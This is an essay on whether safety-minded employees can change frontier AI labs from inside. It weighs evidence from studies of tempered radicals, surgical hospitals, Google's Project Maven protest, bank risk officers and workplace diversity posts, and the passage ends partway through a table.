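# Can insiders reform the institutions they join? The evidence, and what it implies for frontier AI labs

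## The question and a test for a single decision

Some people who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe work for the companies that build it, hoping to make those companies safer. Others who share this fear think these employees help the companies race by doing useful work for them and making them look responsible. The two camps disagree about what a person inside such a company can achieve.

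Both positions were argued publicly after the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints the directors of OpenAI's business, announced in September 2026 that Paul Christiano would join its board and its Safety and Security Committee. Christiano is an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI and later for the US government. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 15% within three years. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that he was joining because OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it chose to. He also wrote that he was not endorsing OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge every developer by behaviour they can verify. One reader replied that AI companies had "captured"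 AI safety over the past decade, and took Christiano's association with OpenAI as a commitment not to talk honestly about it. Within weeks, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, asked safety-minded researchers to leave, while granting that insiders have far more information and resources than the public.

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Many of these companies began as idealistic research groups that prized openness, as the Axios reporter Maria Curi recounts in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (2026), and the word "lab" is left over from that time. By September 2026 Anthropic was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns,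 warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

Safety-minded staff are the lab employees who give high priority to preventing severe harm from AI, whether or not they belong to a safety team. Many do technical research, such as looking for ways to supervise models that outperform their supervisors or trying to work out from a model's internals how it reaches an answer. The online essay *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* makes the case for doing this research inside a lab, where researchers have a great deal of computing power, money for contractors and data, and models that the public cannot yet use. Other staff help decide how a model should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) explained that he was joining Anthropic mainly to help design the document that sets out the character and conduct of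 its model, Claude. Some staff do ordinary engineering. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) describes spending two years at Anthropic, first training models to operate computers and then leading a research infrastructure team.

### The basic concepts

An *insider reformer* is anyone who works in an institution and tries to change what it does, whether a director on a safety committee or a junior engineer who circulates a memo. In a 1970 book on organisations in decline, the economist Albert Hirschman described two options for such a person, *voice* (objecting from within) and *exit* (leaving). Voice can be more effective when the person might leave. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their top researchers.

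*Cooptation* happens when an institution protects itself by taking critics into its structure, whether or not it gives them power. *Absorption* happens when an insider's own beliefs, aims or standards move toward those of the institution. Either can occur without the other. A critic may sit on an advisory board for years without softening their views, while the company cites the appointment to regulators. An engineer with no public profile may stop worrying after two years at a lab, even though this does nothing for the lab's reputation.

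The critic on the company's advisory board gives it *legitimacy*, which is acceptance by the public, recruits, courts or regulators because an institution appears to act properly. Ordinary recruitment can also provide legitimacy. In the discussion of an online essay, *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, a reader asked about 80,000 Hours, a careers adviser known for steering people toward work that does good. The reader wanted to know whether some of its good reputation passes to labs when it recommends jobs there, as in a brand partnership.

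*Decoupling* is a gap between what an organisation has promised and what follows. Researchers long used the word for a gap between policy and practice. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) drew attention to a second gap, between practice and the result it is meant to achieve. AI labs publish safety frameworks, which set out the tests and safeguards that apply as their models become more capable. A lab that skips a required test has decoupled policy from practice. If it runs every test but the tests cannot detect the danger, it has decoupled practice from result, even though its staff may be entirely sincere. This second gap is most likely where outsiders cannot easily see what an organisation does or measure whether it works, which fairly describes AI safety. One researcher who resigned from Anthropic in 2026 made a complaint of this sort. According to The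 Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called the labs' safety work inadequate to the pressure it operates under, but did not call it fake.

The last concept is the *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened without the insider, including what a replacement would have done. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes how this question feels to safety researchers at the labs: less conscientious people will take their place if they stop, but they risk taking part in enormous harm if they continue.

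People often confuse the question of how things would differ without the company with the question of how they would differ if one person didn't work there. On the first question, Carlsmith felt worse about an AI landscape without Anthropic than about today's, though he was less sure than he would have liked. Zarkesh, after working there, found the company's net effect hard to justify. Carlsmith did not treat that net effect as decisive for his own choice, because he knew of people who seemed to him to do good inside institutions he rated much lower.

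### Four outcomes

Suppose a reformer has spent three years at a lab. The lab may have decided something differently because of her. She may have changed. Her presence may have led outsiders to trust the lab more than its conduct deserved. Or none of these may have happened, and the lab did what it would have done with anyone else in her job.

All of these outcomes can occur in one career. An insider may win a delay to one release, lose ten other arguments, come to feel that those ten did not matter much, and appear in a recruitment video. Evidence for any one outcome is therefore weak evidence against the others, yet much of the public dispute consists of one side citing a changed decision and the other citing the video.

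Zarkesh's letter describes such a mixture. It credits Anthropic with real sacrifices, saying the company had embedded outside evaluators, delayed its next large training run and moved a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety. It also says that Anthropic sped up the race by pushing the frontier, and that the company's belief in its own good intentions made compromises easier to justify. Finally, the letter reports Zarkesh's own absorption.

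### Why the evidence is hard to read

Journalists and scholars mostly interview reformers who had some success. Those who failed have often left, have little to say, or may not be free to speak. When readers of his *Personal statement* asked, Christiano confirmed that he had signed OpenAI's standard agreement when he left, which included a promise not to disparage the company. He had not discussed this publicly before. Nobody can calculate a success rate from the reformers who spoke without also counting those who kept quiet, which is impossible.

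Insiders also have to report on themselves, and absorption impairs the judgment they would need to notice it. Zarkesh had doubts while still at Anthropic but did not see the extent of their own motivated reasoning until after leaving. *Should you work at a frontier AI company* (80,000 Hours, 2024) lists social incentives that make it harder to think objectively about risks among the drawbacks of such jobs. People who leave have a motive too, because they have reason to conclude that the job they gave up was harmful. A record made before joining is better evidence than later accounts from either group. Before he started, Carlsmith wrote that he put the chance of AI destroying humanity's future in double digits and that no company, Anthropic included, had an adequate plan. Anyone can compare that with what he writes in 2028. Even then, a change of mind would not prove absorption, because he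 might have learned something, and he declined to promise that his views would stay the same.

Outside pressure tends to arrive together with inside pressure. Curi reports that OpenAI, which had resisted regulation, came to back a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. Employees told her they had helped push the company there. A spokesperson attributed the company's positions to what it was seeing in its own technology. Sources close to the labs told her that executives were also adapting to a political backlash. All three accounts may be partly right. Timing seldom helps to separate inside pressure from outside pressure. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes an insider's protest, a surge of public attention and calls from chief executives for a slowdown, all within days of one another that September.

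Selection can also produce differences in opinion, because people who join a lab differ from those who do not, and people who stay differ from those who leave. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a post quoted by Nolan that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior people might see more alarming information, but it might equally be that the early recruits, who now hold the senior posts, were already the most worried, or that worried people win promotion there. A survey of staff on a single day could not distinguish these explanations. For the same reason, finding that lab employees trust their employer more than outside researchers do would not demonstrate absorption, since those who trusted it least may never have applied.

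### The attribution test

These difficulties are worst for sweeping questions, such as whether safety-minded staff have made the labs safer overall. A single decision is easier to handle. Four questions help to judge whether staff caused it:

1. Did staff ask for this before the decision?
2. Did it cost the institution something?
3. Can law, customers, rivals or publicity explain it as well?
4. Did it last once attention had passed?

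A dated request guards against insiders claiming credit afterwards. The request should also be specific, and the number of other requests that failed matters, because staff who ask for forty things will get a few of them by luck. What the institution gave up matters because it may make changes that require little sacrifice for show, or because it meant to make them anyway. The question about other explanations matters most for establishing cause, and enthusiasts skip it. How long the change lasts helps distinguish a changed practice from a gesture.

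The questions about cost and duration show whether a real change happened, and the other two help identify who caused it. A new law, for example, may force a lab to make an expensive and permanent change that its staff had nothing to do with.

Suppose a lab plans to release a model on 1 March. On 10 January, nine members of its testing team ask in writing for a six-week delay so that outside specialists can check whether the model helps people break into computer networks. On 5 February, a newspaper reports that criminals have used a rival's model for such a break-in. On 12 February, the lab postpones the release to mid-April and loses a $30 million contract as a result.

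Staff asked first, and the delay was expensive. But the newspaper story came a week before the decision and could explain it alone, so a test needs a fact that fits only one of the two explanations. If the minutes of a meeting on 28 January show that managers had already agreed to the delay, the story was not the main cause. If managers refused in January and reversed themselves after the story, publicity was the main cause. The memo might still have mattered in that case, because without a ready plan, managers might have settled for a press statement.

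The lab has changed its practice if outside specialists get six weeks with each of the next two models. If they get four days once press coverage has faded, the lab only delayed one release. And if its advertising still mentions the April delay by then, that delay has also helped protect the lab from criticism.

The test tends to give staff too little credit. Managers sometimes drop a plan because they expect staff to object, and no memo records the reason. Staff may also be the source of the outside pressure. If an employee's disclosure led to the newspaper story, publicity is not a rival explanation. When the record is thin, often the most we can say is that staff possibly changed the decision.

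### What each kind of evidence can show

Randomised experiments provide the strongest evidence on general claims about insiders. If chance decides who enters an institution, those who enter and those who do not start out alike on average, and a later difference in their views comes from the institution. A natural experiment uses nearly random assignment that researchers did not arrange, such as a conscription lottery. Both methods measure an average effect on a group and cannot show who influenced a particular decision. Labs do not hire by lottery, so readers have to judge how far results from an army or a ministry apply to them.

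The next kind of evidence comes from large samples. The sociologist Philip Selznick developed the idea of cooptation in the 1940s by studying a single American agency, the Tennessee Valley Authority, which won local support by letting powerful farming interests into its decisions. One case can show that cooptation happens, but not that it is a pattern across organisations. *Desperately Seeking Selznick* tested the idea on five years of performance data from 500 organisations and found support for it, with evidence that outside partners can bias an organisation's actions toward its better-off clients. Those whom an institution coopts may therefore gain real power in return. Selection is still a problem in a large sample, though, because organisations with influential partners may differ from the rest in other ways.

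Matched comparisons address that problem by pairing people or organisations that are similar on whatever the researchers could measure. Differences they could not measure remain, such as how much a recruit trusted the company before joining. A well-matched small study can be more informative than a large crude one, so the ranking of these two kinds of evidence is loose.

Case studies use documents and dates to trace one institution or decision. They can show the order of events and how pressure from a memo reached a boardroom, but not how often that happens. When the question is only who caused one decision, the ranking of evidence nearly reverses, and a dated memo is better evidence than any experiment.

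Testimony is the weakest kind of evidence about causes, but it is often the only source for what people said in a closed meeting. It deserves more weight when it runs against the speaker's interest. Nolan reports that Marks and Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, publicly supported a departing colleague's warnings while keeping their jobs. Their support is good evidence of what they believe, but it doesn't yet show that the company acted on those beliefs.

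## Persuading quietly and organising colleagues

Most insider reformers never protest in public. They try to persuade colleagues and managers gradually while keeping their jobs. Meyerson and Scully (1995), in *Crossroads Tempered Radicalism and the Politics of Ambivalence and Change*, called such people *tempered radicals*, meaning employees who are committed both to their organisation and to a cause, community or ideology at odds with its dominant culture. An engineer who likes working at an AI lab and wants it to do well, but thinks it is moving much too fast, would fit this definition, though someone who took the job only to sabotage the company would not.

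Holding both commitments is uncomfortable. *Tempered Radicalism*, a short paper that takes its examples from women in mostly male workplaces, describes leaving and assimilating as the two usual ways to end the discomfort. One woman in the paper wanted her employer to provide child care on site. She might lose a promotion if she campaigned at once, but waiting until she was senior might mean putting off her concerns for too long. According to the paper, waiting is also risky because people who learn to be insiders may become less likely to use their position for the cause. A safety researcher who plans to speak up after reaching senior management faces the same choice.

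### Tactics, from quiet to open

Meyerson (2004), in *The Tempered Radicals*, describes a range of tactics. The quietest is *disruptive self-expression*, which means openly behaving in a way the workplace does not expect. One department manager took time off for the Jewish holidays, although nobody else in his office did. His staff felt freer to observe their own holidays, and they followed his example as they rose through the company. The company eventually adopted a personnel policy accommodating religious observance.

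A *small win* is a change so modest that nobody bothers to fight it. An environmentalist in Meyerson's account persuaded her company to put recycling bins under desks, set computers to switch off automatically and buy fair-trade coffee. Small wins give people confidence and attract allies, with little personal risk. Meyerson also suggests that they may be the best antidote to cooptation, because they remind reformers of what they care about. That seems doubtful, since repeated small wins could just as easily convince a reformer that things are going well, and a company could use minor projects to keep a critic busy.

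Reformers can also argue in terms that managers already accept. An employee of an automotive technology company who cared passionately about the environment told Meyerson that he relied on long-term financial arguments when he pushed for green technology. This is sensible, but it works only while the cause is profitable. A safety team that has always defended testing as good for sales will be in a weak position when a test threatens a lucrative release.

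The most open tactic is to recruit allies and act as a group. A trainee at a large Swiss bank, whom Meyerson calls David Welton, wanted the bank to audit its social and environmental conduct. Some executives already regarded him as a loose cannon. He spent most of a year winning over the other trainees in his programme for future leaders, then put the proposal to top executives in the group's name. They approved it and appointed him joint leader of a task force. Welton thought he would have changed only a few minds on his own. Meyerson's account stops at the task force, so it doesn't show whether the bank lent money differently afterwards.

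The research behind these examples began with 30 interviews that Meyerson and Scully conducted in the late 1980s, with people ranging from secretaries to neurosurgeons. In 1995 Meyerson interviewed 182 people in three companies, plus 56 professionals elsewhere who identified themselves as change agents. The interviews are good evidence of what tempered radicals do, but poor evidence of how often it works. People who tried to change their employer and gave up are unlikely to describe themselves as change agents, and Meyerson had no comparison group of similar companies without such employees. The accounts of what the reformers achieved also come mainly from the reformers.

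### The conference that became a customer visit

Meyerson's most detailed case took place at Hewlett-Packard (HP), the computer company, in the late 1990s. A scientist interested in technology for environmental sustainability approached Barbara Waugh, the director of strategic change for HP's industrial research lab. Waugh asked around, found people all over the company who shared the interest but did not know of one another, and decided to bring them together at a conference. The subject was so unfamiliar that one top executive assumed the event was about sustaining profits.

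Eight months into the planning, HP cancelled all conferences to save money. The head of product stewardship, who was going to co-sponsor the event, told Waugh to call it off and warned that she would be at risk if she continued. Waugh noticed that some of her speakers came from important HP customers, including an executive vice president of 3M, so she renamed the conference a customer visit. She got rid of every poster and document that used the word "conference", and told employees by voicemail and email that anyone interested could attend.

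In September 1998, 150 people met for two days. They heard presentations from customers, a business professor's talk on the profits to be made from green thinking, and Native American drumming by one of the lab's directors. They left as members of a network with its own newsletter and web page. By 2004 the network had about 500 employees, HP gave preference to suppliers with sound environmental practices, and the company had been the lead technology sponsor of a world summit on sustainable development.

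The meeting clearly happened because Waugh did not obey the cancellation. The later changes are harder to credit to her. HP had recently unveiled a mile-long exhibition about the evolution of life and mass extinctions at several of its sites, and its co-founder Bill Hewlett had come to see it, so there was already interest in the environment at the top of the company. Meyerson does not report what the supplier policy cost. Some of the story comes from a book that Waugh published herself.

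Her manoeuvre got around a budget rule, and nothing in the account suggests that HP's managers objected to the subject. A reformer who wants to stop something that managers badly want to do will achieve little by renaming it.

Meyerson herself writes that collective action is more effective than quiet tactics for big, specific goals, such as a significant change to company policy or to how the company distributes its resources, particularly for people without the authority to order the change.

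### The same reform in three hospitals

Kellogg's *Operating Room* (2009) is a better test of that claim because it compares a success with a failure. American surgical residents (surgeons in training) used to work 100 to 120 hours a week. A new national rule limited them to 80 from July 2003, but a survey that Kellogg cites found that first-year residents kept to the limit in only a third of general surgery programmes during the first year. The other hospitals had adopted the limit as policy without following it in practice.

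Kellogg spent 15 months observing two teaching hospitals, which she called Advent and Bayshore. They had similar surgical programmes and similar records, and they prepared for the rule in the same way, by adding a night team a year early. Until then, first-year residents, or interns, had done all the routine paperwork and checks on their patients, and stayed until about 9 p.m. to finish. The plan required them to hand any work unfinished at 6 p.m. to the night team and go home at 7 p.m. But the night team included more senior residents, and in surgery a junior did not ask a senior to do routine work.

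Many senior residents and staff surgeons resisted. They gossiped about interns who tried to hand over work, and some surgeons put less effort into teaching them. Night residents claimed to have forgotten tasks handed to them, and the chief residents then blamed the interns.

The two hospitals had almost the same number of people on the side of reform. At Advent, Kellogg counted 12 supporters among the more senior residents and 20 interns who stood to benefit; the figures at Bayshore were 11 and 23. At both hospitals, reformers met in cafeterias and on-call rooms, swapped stories of defiance, worked out answers to the surgeons' arguments and persuaded the directors of surgery to restate the rule. About five months in, both hospitals were in open conflict. By the end of the study, Advent's interns were working about 80 hours a week, while Bayshore's were still working about 100.

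Kellogg attributes the difference to *relational spaces*, her term for places where reformers from every rank whose cooperation the reform needs can talk away from their opponents and the daily work. Advent's reformers had such spaces. Bayshore's reformers could meet away from their opponents, but they did not organise across ranks. The mix of ranks mattered because the reform changed what people of different ranks did for each other. An intern could leave at 7 p.m. only if a senior resident had agreed to take the work and would stand by that agreement when a surgeon complained.

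The two hospitals also differed in other ways. Advent had the more prestigious programme, which might have made it more open to change. Kellogg argues that if prestige were the explanation, people would have attempted the change throughout Advent, but they did so only in particular spaces. Bayshore had a higher proportion of women among its residents, and women generally favoured shorter hours more than men did, so reform should have been easier there.

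Both groups of reformers had advantages that most insiders lack, because a regulator had imposed the rule and their directors supported it. Kellogg's study is therefore about whether staff can make an institution carry out a policy it has already adopted. Employees of an AI lab are in that position when they want it to run the tests promised in its safety framework, but not when they want it to adopt a policy its leaders oppose.

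Organising across ranks did not guarantee success either. In *Making the Cut*, Kellogg (2012) compared Advent with a third hospital, Calhoun, where reformers did organise with one another and slightly outnumbered Advent's, but still lost. Their opponents associated the new practice with the coalition's lower-status members, belittled the higher-status members for taking part, and welcomed back those who gave it up. An MIT News profile of Kellogg adds that defenders of long hours called the reforms "feminine". The higher-status reformers had the most to lose from such talk, and they drifted away. Opponents of safety measures at a lab could likewise treat caution as a sign that someone cannot build good models.

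### Health benefits for same-sex partners

Health insurance for the partners of gay and lesbian employees provides a larger sample than a few hospitals for judging how often organised employees succeed, because hundreds of American companies faced the same demand over the same period. No major corporation offered it in 1990, but more than 200 of the Fortune 500, the country's largest companies by revenue, did by early 2004, according to *Working It Out* (Raeburn, 2004). By June 2006 the number had reached 263, according to a count by the Human Rights Campaign, an advocacy group, reported by CNN Money (2006). By then voters had rejected gay marriage in 26 of the 27 states that had voted on it, so the companies were not simply following the electorate.

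HP was among the early adopters, and Meyerson describes how its employees campaigned for the benefits. They had raised the issue for a decade when the executive team decided against it. Waugh, who was personnel director of HP Labs and had two children with her female partner, thought of resigning. Instead she sent questionnaires to gay colleagues and straight friends, asking how hostility to gay people had affected their work. Some employees had been harassed, and one was thinking of leaving for a start-up that would insure her partner, who was about to have a baby. Waugh turned the replies into a 25-minute play, and 13 employees performed it for the personnel managers and, two weeks later, for the chief executive and his staff. A chorus in the background read out the names of competitors that already offered the benefits. Employees staged the play 60 times in six months, and HP reversed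 its decision within that time.

This is stronger evidence of influence than the sustainability conference, because the executives had considered and rejected the change shortly before the campaign changed their minds. It also shows how hard it is to separate the effect of inside pressure from other causes. The competitors on the chorus's list gave the executives a separate reason to change the policy, and without them the play might have moved its audience but not changed the policy.

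Raeburn surveyed 94 companies with and without gay employee networks, and interviewed 69 of the networks and 10 executives. She found that most of the companies that adopted the benefits did so only after groups of lesbian, gay and bisexual employees had pressed for them. But a company might have adopted them a year or two later without that pressure.

In *Effects of Movements and Opportunities on the Adoption of Same-Sex Partner Health Benefits*, Chuang, Church and Hu tried to measure the difference the groups made. They followed 933 companies that had appeared on the Fortune 500 at some time between 1990 and 2002. In 82 of them, employees had formed a gay and lesbian group before the company offered the benefits. Among companies that did not yet offer the benefits, those with a group adopted them at 9.77 times the rate of those without. If 2% of the companies without a group adopted the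 benefits in a given year, nearly one in five otherwise similar companies with a group would have done so.

A tolerant company is more likely both to have a gay employee group and to offer the benefits, so tolerance could explain some of the link between them. To account for this, Chuang and colleagues estimated how likely each company was to have a group, based on its size, industry and legal surroundings and the number of groups at other companies nearby, and adjusted their results accordingly. None of these measures directly captures how sympathetic a company's executives were. The estimated effect of the groups is also less solid than it looks, because it lost statistical significance in the fullest version of their model, which they attribute to overlap between the variables. Employee groups probably sped up adoption, but probably by less than a factor of ten.

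They also found that employers adopted the benefits faster when other employers had been defending them in the press as good business, for instance because they helped with recruitment. Moral arguments in the press made no detectable difference, which supports the advice to make the case in terms the institution already uses. Insiders also seem to matter most where outside advocates are weak. Having an employee group was less of an advantage where local advocacy organisations were in a stronger position, with their funding concentrated in fewer hands. The advantage fell from about 8.5 times to 5 times with a typical increase in that concentration.

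However, AI labs face very different competitive pressures from these companies. Competition favoured partner benefits because a company that refused them could lose good employees to one that offered them. Competition for staff may also favour safety measures that slow a lab down, but competition for customers and technical leadership works against them. The success of partner benefits is therefore little evidence of whether insiders could win a delay that rivals would gladly exploit.

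### Google and Project Maven

A closer precedent is the 2018 campaign at Google against Project Maven, a US Department of Defense programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google's part in it became public in March. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) reports that 3,000 employees signed an open letter in April. The letter asked Google to cancel the project and to adopt and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. In June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published a set of AI principles. In October, it withdrew from bidding for JEDI, a large military cloud computing contract.

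The employees got most of the first demand and part of the second. Google let the contract run out instead of cancelling it. In its principles, Google ruled out AI for weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, but said it would keep working with armed forces in other areas.

The employees do well on the attribution test at first. They made a specific, dated request, and Google gave up government business within about two months. The main rival explanation is bad publicity, but employees created much of it, so its effect is hard to separate from theirs. Google probably would not have dropped the contract that June without them.

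Google removed the weapons pledge from its principles in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. The Department of Defense had meanwhile continued Maven with other contractors, including Palantir. The campaign changed what Google did for several years and gave other companies' employees an example to follow, but it did not stop the military from getting the technology. Employees who object mainly to their own company's involvement can count the campaign as a success. Someone worried about the technology's effects in the world would need to know whether the replacement was slower or worse, which is much harder to establish.

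### Why it worked, and whether it would work again

Belfield explains the campaign through *bargaining power*, meaning how much each side can harm the other by refusing to agree, and how well it can withstand the harm to itself. Google could not easily replace AI specialists. Those with little or no industry experience were earning between $300,000 and $500,000 a year, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI company DeepMind, said in 2019 that there were too few researchers and that they could leave if they chose. Their threat to leave was credible. In a small British survey that Belfield cites, 16% of people working in AI had left a company over a product they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of tech workers generally. Google's products also needed constant maintenance, and, unlike a contractor such as Palantir, it depended on the goodwill of ordinary consumers.

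Workers who are hard to replace still have to want the same thing. Belfield argues that AI researchers shared a culture because they attended the same few conferences and published in the same places. They also had practice, as an open letter against autonomous weapons had been circulating since 2015 and eventually gathered 4,500 signatures from AI and robotics researchers. Google's employees could therefore build on an existing argument. Their demand was also easy to unite around, since they were asking the company to refuse one thing. Belfield compares employees in this position to a third party with a veto, whose consent managers and the government had not realised they needed.

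Other campaigns at Google in the same year show the limits of this power. When news emerged in August of Dragonfly, a secret project to build a censored search engine for China, employees had to write another open letter. Two of them complained that organising against each new project was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". A one-day walkout over sexual harassment that November drew 20,000 people and helped to end forced arbitration for full-time workers, but employees did not win a standing say over which projects Google took on.

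Belfield foresaw several ways the employees' position could weaken. Universities were training more specialists. A larger workforce that had not grown up around the same small conferences might be less united. Companies would need fewer highly skilled people if they moved from research to routine implementation. Employees already lacked unions, and non-disclosure agreements restricted what they could say even after they left.

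There are signs that some of this has happened. In *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, Reis (2025) writes that AI workers seem to be resisting less, and that large AI companies are doing more military work with less opposition from staff. Her evidence for this is thin, as she acknowledges, and some of it comes from outside the academic literature. Less protest could also mean that employees have changed their minds about military work, or that those who objected most have left.

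Fear is another possible reason. *The Future of Tech Labor* (Sum, Konvicka and colleagues, 2025), based on interviews with 44 people organising tech workers in the United States, describes mass layoffs, insecure jobs and increasingly common retaliation against organisers. Foreign employees whose visas depend on their employer have even more reason to keep quiet. Sum and colleagues recruited largely through organising networks and included warehouse staff and gig workers as well as engineers, so their findings apply better to the wider industry than to sought-after researchers at OpenAI or Anthropic. Scarcity still seems to give those researchers leverage, judging by the OpenAI investor's remark to Curi about keeping top researchers.

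Shared culture may be the harder condition to meet. Employees had only to decide whether they opposed Maven, whereas safety-minded staff disagree about which risks are worst, how much delay to accept and whether to work at the labs at all. Kellogg's study of hospitals suggests that they would also need allies outside the safety teams, among the people who train the models and decide when to release them.

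Even top researchers may not stay scarce. Sum and colleagues already list engineers among those who have lost jobs as tech companies adopted AI. A lab that can hand more of its research to its own models has less to fear from researchers who threaten to leave, so employees who intend to use that threat have a reason to do so early.

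## Holding a post created to prevent harm

Employees who can threaten to leave have power only while the company needs them. A formal post might give an insider more durable power. Companies employ risk officers, compliance officers, diversity managers and AI ethics researchers to prevent particular harms, so people in these jobs can raise those harms openly. But a company may create such a job to satisfy a regulator and leave every important decision with the people who made those decisions before.

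The best evidence comes from banks and from employers' efforts to diversify their management, because many organisations set up similar posts and researchers could measure what happened next. The evidence from AI companies is mostly interviews.

### Risk officers before and during the financial crisis

A bank's traders can earn large bonuses from bets that pay off in most years and lose catastrophically in a few. The chief risk officer is supposed to keep such bets within limits across the whole bank. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) asked whether banks that gave this officer more power had a lower risk of large losses. They studied 72 American bank holding companies (companies that own banks), which together held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007.

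Ellul and Yerramilli scored each company every year on six measures. Four concern the risk officer: whether the company had one, whether the officer ranked as an executive, whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, excluding shares and options. Relative pay is a rough guide to power inside a company. The other two concern the board committee that oversees risk: whether any of its independent directors had worked in banking or finance, and whether it met more often than the average committee. They combined the six into one index using principal component analysis, which chooses the weights so that a single number captures as much of the variation in the measures as possible. They got similar results when they added a measure of whether the managers' main risk committee reported to the board instead of the chief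 executive.

Their main outcome was *tail risk*, the average fall in a company's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year. For the typical company this was 4.7%. Companies that scored one standard deviation higher on the index before the crisis had 10.64% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. Over the whole period from 1995 to 2010, the difference was between 5.4% and 13.2%, depending on the method. For the typical company, that would mean an average loss of 4.1% to 4.4% on those days instead of 4.7%.

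This is a modest gain, and the index is a poor guide to how any single bank will fare. Wells Fargo had the highest score in the sample before the crisis and was strong enough in 2008 to buy its failing rival Wachovia, but Wachovia had also scored above average.

Cautious banks might both appoint powerful risk officers and avoid dangerous bets, in which case the officers would deserve little of the credit. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this explanation. Companies that did worst in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk functions in the following years and did not strengthen them any more than other companies did, which suggests that their attitude to risk was fairly fixed. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore compared each company with itself over time, which removes the effect of any permanent attitude. They also predicted each company's score from how much other companies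 of similar size had strengthened their risk functions after 1998, since those companies' decisions should not reflect its own appetite for risk. Higher scores still went with lower tail risk. However, a board that became more cautious could have both promoted the risk officer and cut the bank's risks, and Ellul and Yerramilli accept that they cannot fully separate the two explanations.

They also could not identify which part of the index explained the difference in tail risk. In the crisis years, the quality of the board committee seemed to explain most of it. Over the longer period, the officer's relative pay mattered more. But when they compared each company with itself over time, neither had a detectable effect alone. High pay for a risk officer is therefore weak evidence that a bank is safe.

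### When a bank has the title without the power

In 1994, 40% of the companies in the sample had a risk officer. By 2008 all of them did, at least on a broad definition. But few of these officers seem to have had much power, since only about a third of the companies had one among their five best-paid executives.

The sociologists Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin studied how having a chief risk officer affected banks' use of derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a loan or a currency. According to a University of Toronto account of their research, which covered the 157 largest American banks from 1995 to 2010, banks with a chief risk officer were substantially more likely to use the riskiest kinds of derivatives but no more likely to use the safer, traditional kinds.

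*The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017) suggests two reasons. The first is that risk managers had lost influence during the boom of the 1990s and tried to regain it by promising to maximise profits for a given level of risk. Those who became chief risk officers brought this agenda with them, and it favoured the new derivatives. The second is *moral licensing*, in which people feel freer to take liberties after doing something responsible. Once a bank had a risk officer, its other managers may have felt less need to police their own departments. A safety team at an AI lab could have the same effect on engineers who assume somebody else has checked.

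Some banks may also have hired risk officers because they were already planning to trade more derivatives. Ellul and Yerramilli found that companies with larger derivatives trading operations tended to have stronger risk functions, which fits that explanation.

After the crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required publicly traded banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019) used this change as a natural experiment in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*. They compared banks that had to create the posts with banks that already had them, before and after the change. They also compared banks just above the $10 billion line with banks just below it. *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions*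 (2023), their summary of the finished study on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, covers 120 variants of the test. The posts were associated with significantly lower risk in 3% of them, about what chance alone would produce, and with significantly higher risk in 14%.

The 2019 version did find strong evidence that banks became less risky after the law passed. But banks that had to create the posts did not improve more than banks that already had them, so something else was probably responsible. The law contained many other measures, including tests of whether banks could survive a crisis.

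The Act required the committee to have an independent chair and at least one expert in risk management, and the officer to report directly to the chief executive and the committee. Balasubramanyan and colleagues could not tell from the banks' public filings whether the committee members understood risk management or whether the officer actually reported to both. Outsiders trying to judge an AI lab's safety officer from its published policies will often have the same difficulty.

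These results may differ from those of Ellul and Yerramilli because of what the bank directors themselves wanted. *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2026) also found that banks became no safer when the Act forced them to adopt a risk committee. Banks that had set one up voluntarily were less risky, especially if the committee had more expertise. The paper's interviews suggest that the committees monitored managers rather than just approving whatever came before them, but that the tasks regulators required left less room for this.

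The bank studies do not settle whether risk committees work only where directors want them to, or whether those same directors would have kept their banks safe without a committee. If the committees do work, the post is useful to a reformer, but if the directors would have been careful anyway, it is only a sign that she has joined a careful institution.

### Making someone responsible for diversity

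American employers have tried many ways to bring more women and Black people into management, so researchers can compare assigning responsibility with other measures. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) followed 708 private workplaces between 1971 and 2002. Medium and large employers had to report to the federal government each year the number of their employees by race, sex and broad type of job. Kalev and colleagues used these reports to see how the makeup of each workplace's management changed after it adopted a measure, allowing for other influences such as size, industry and the local labour market.

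They counted three measures as assigning responsibility: a committee or task force, full-time diversity staff, and an affirmative action plan, in which an employer sets yearly goals and is supposed to put someone in charge of meeting them. The table gives the change in the odds that a manager came from each group.

| Measure | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
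| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | no clear change | +4% |
| Mentoring | no clear change | +24% | no clear change |
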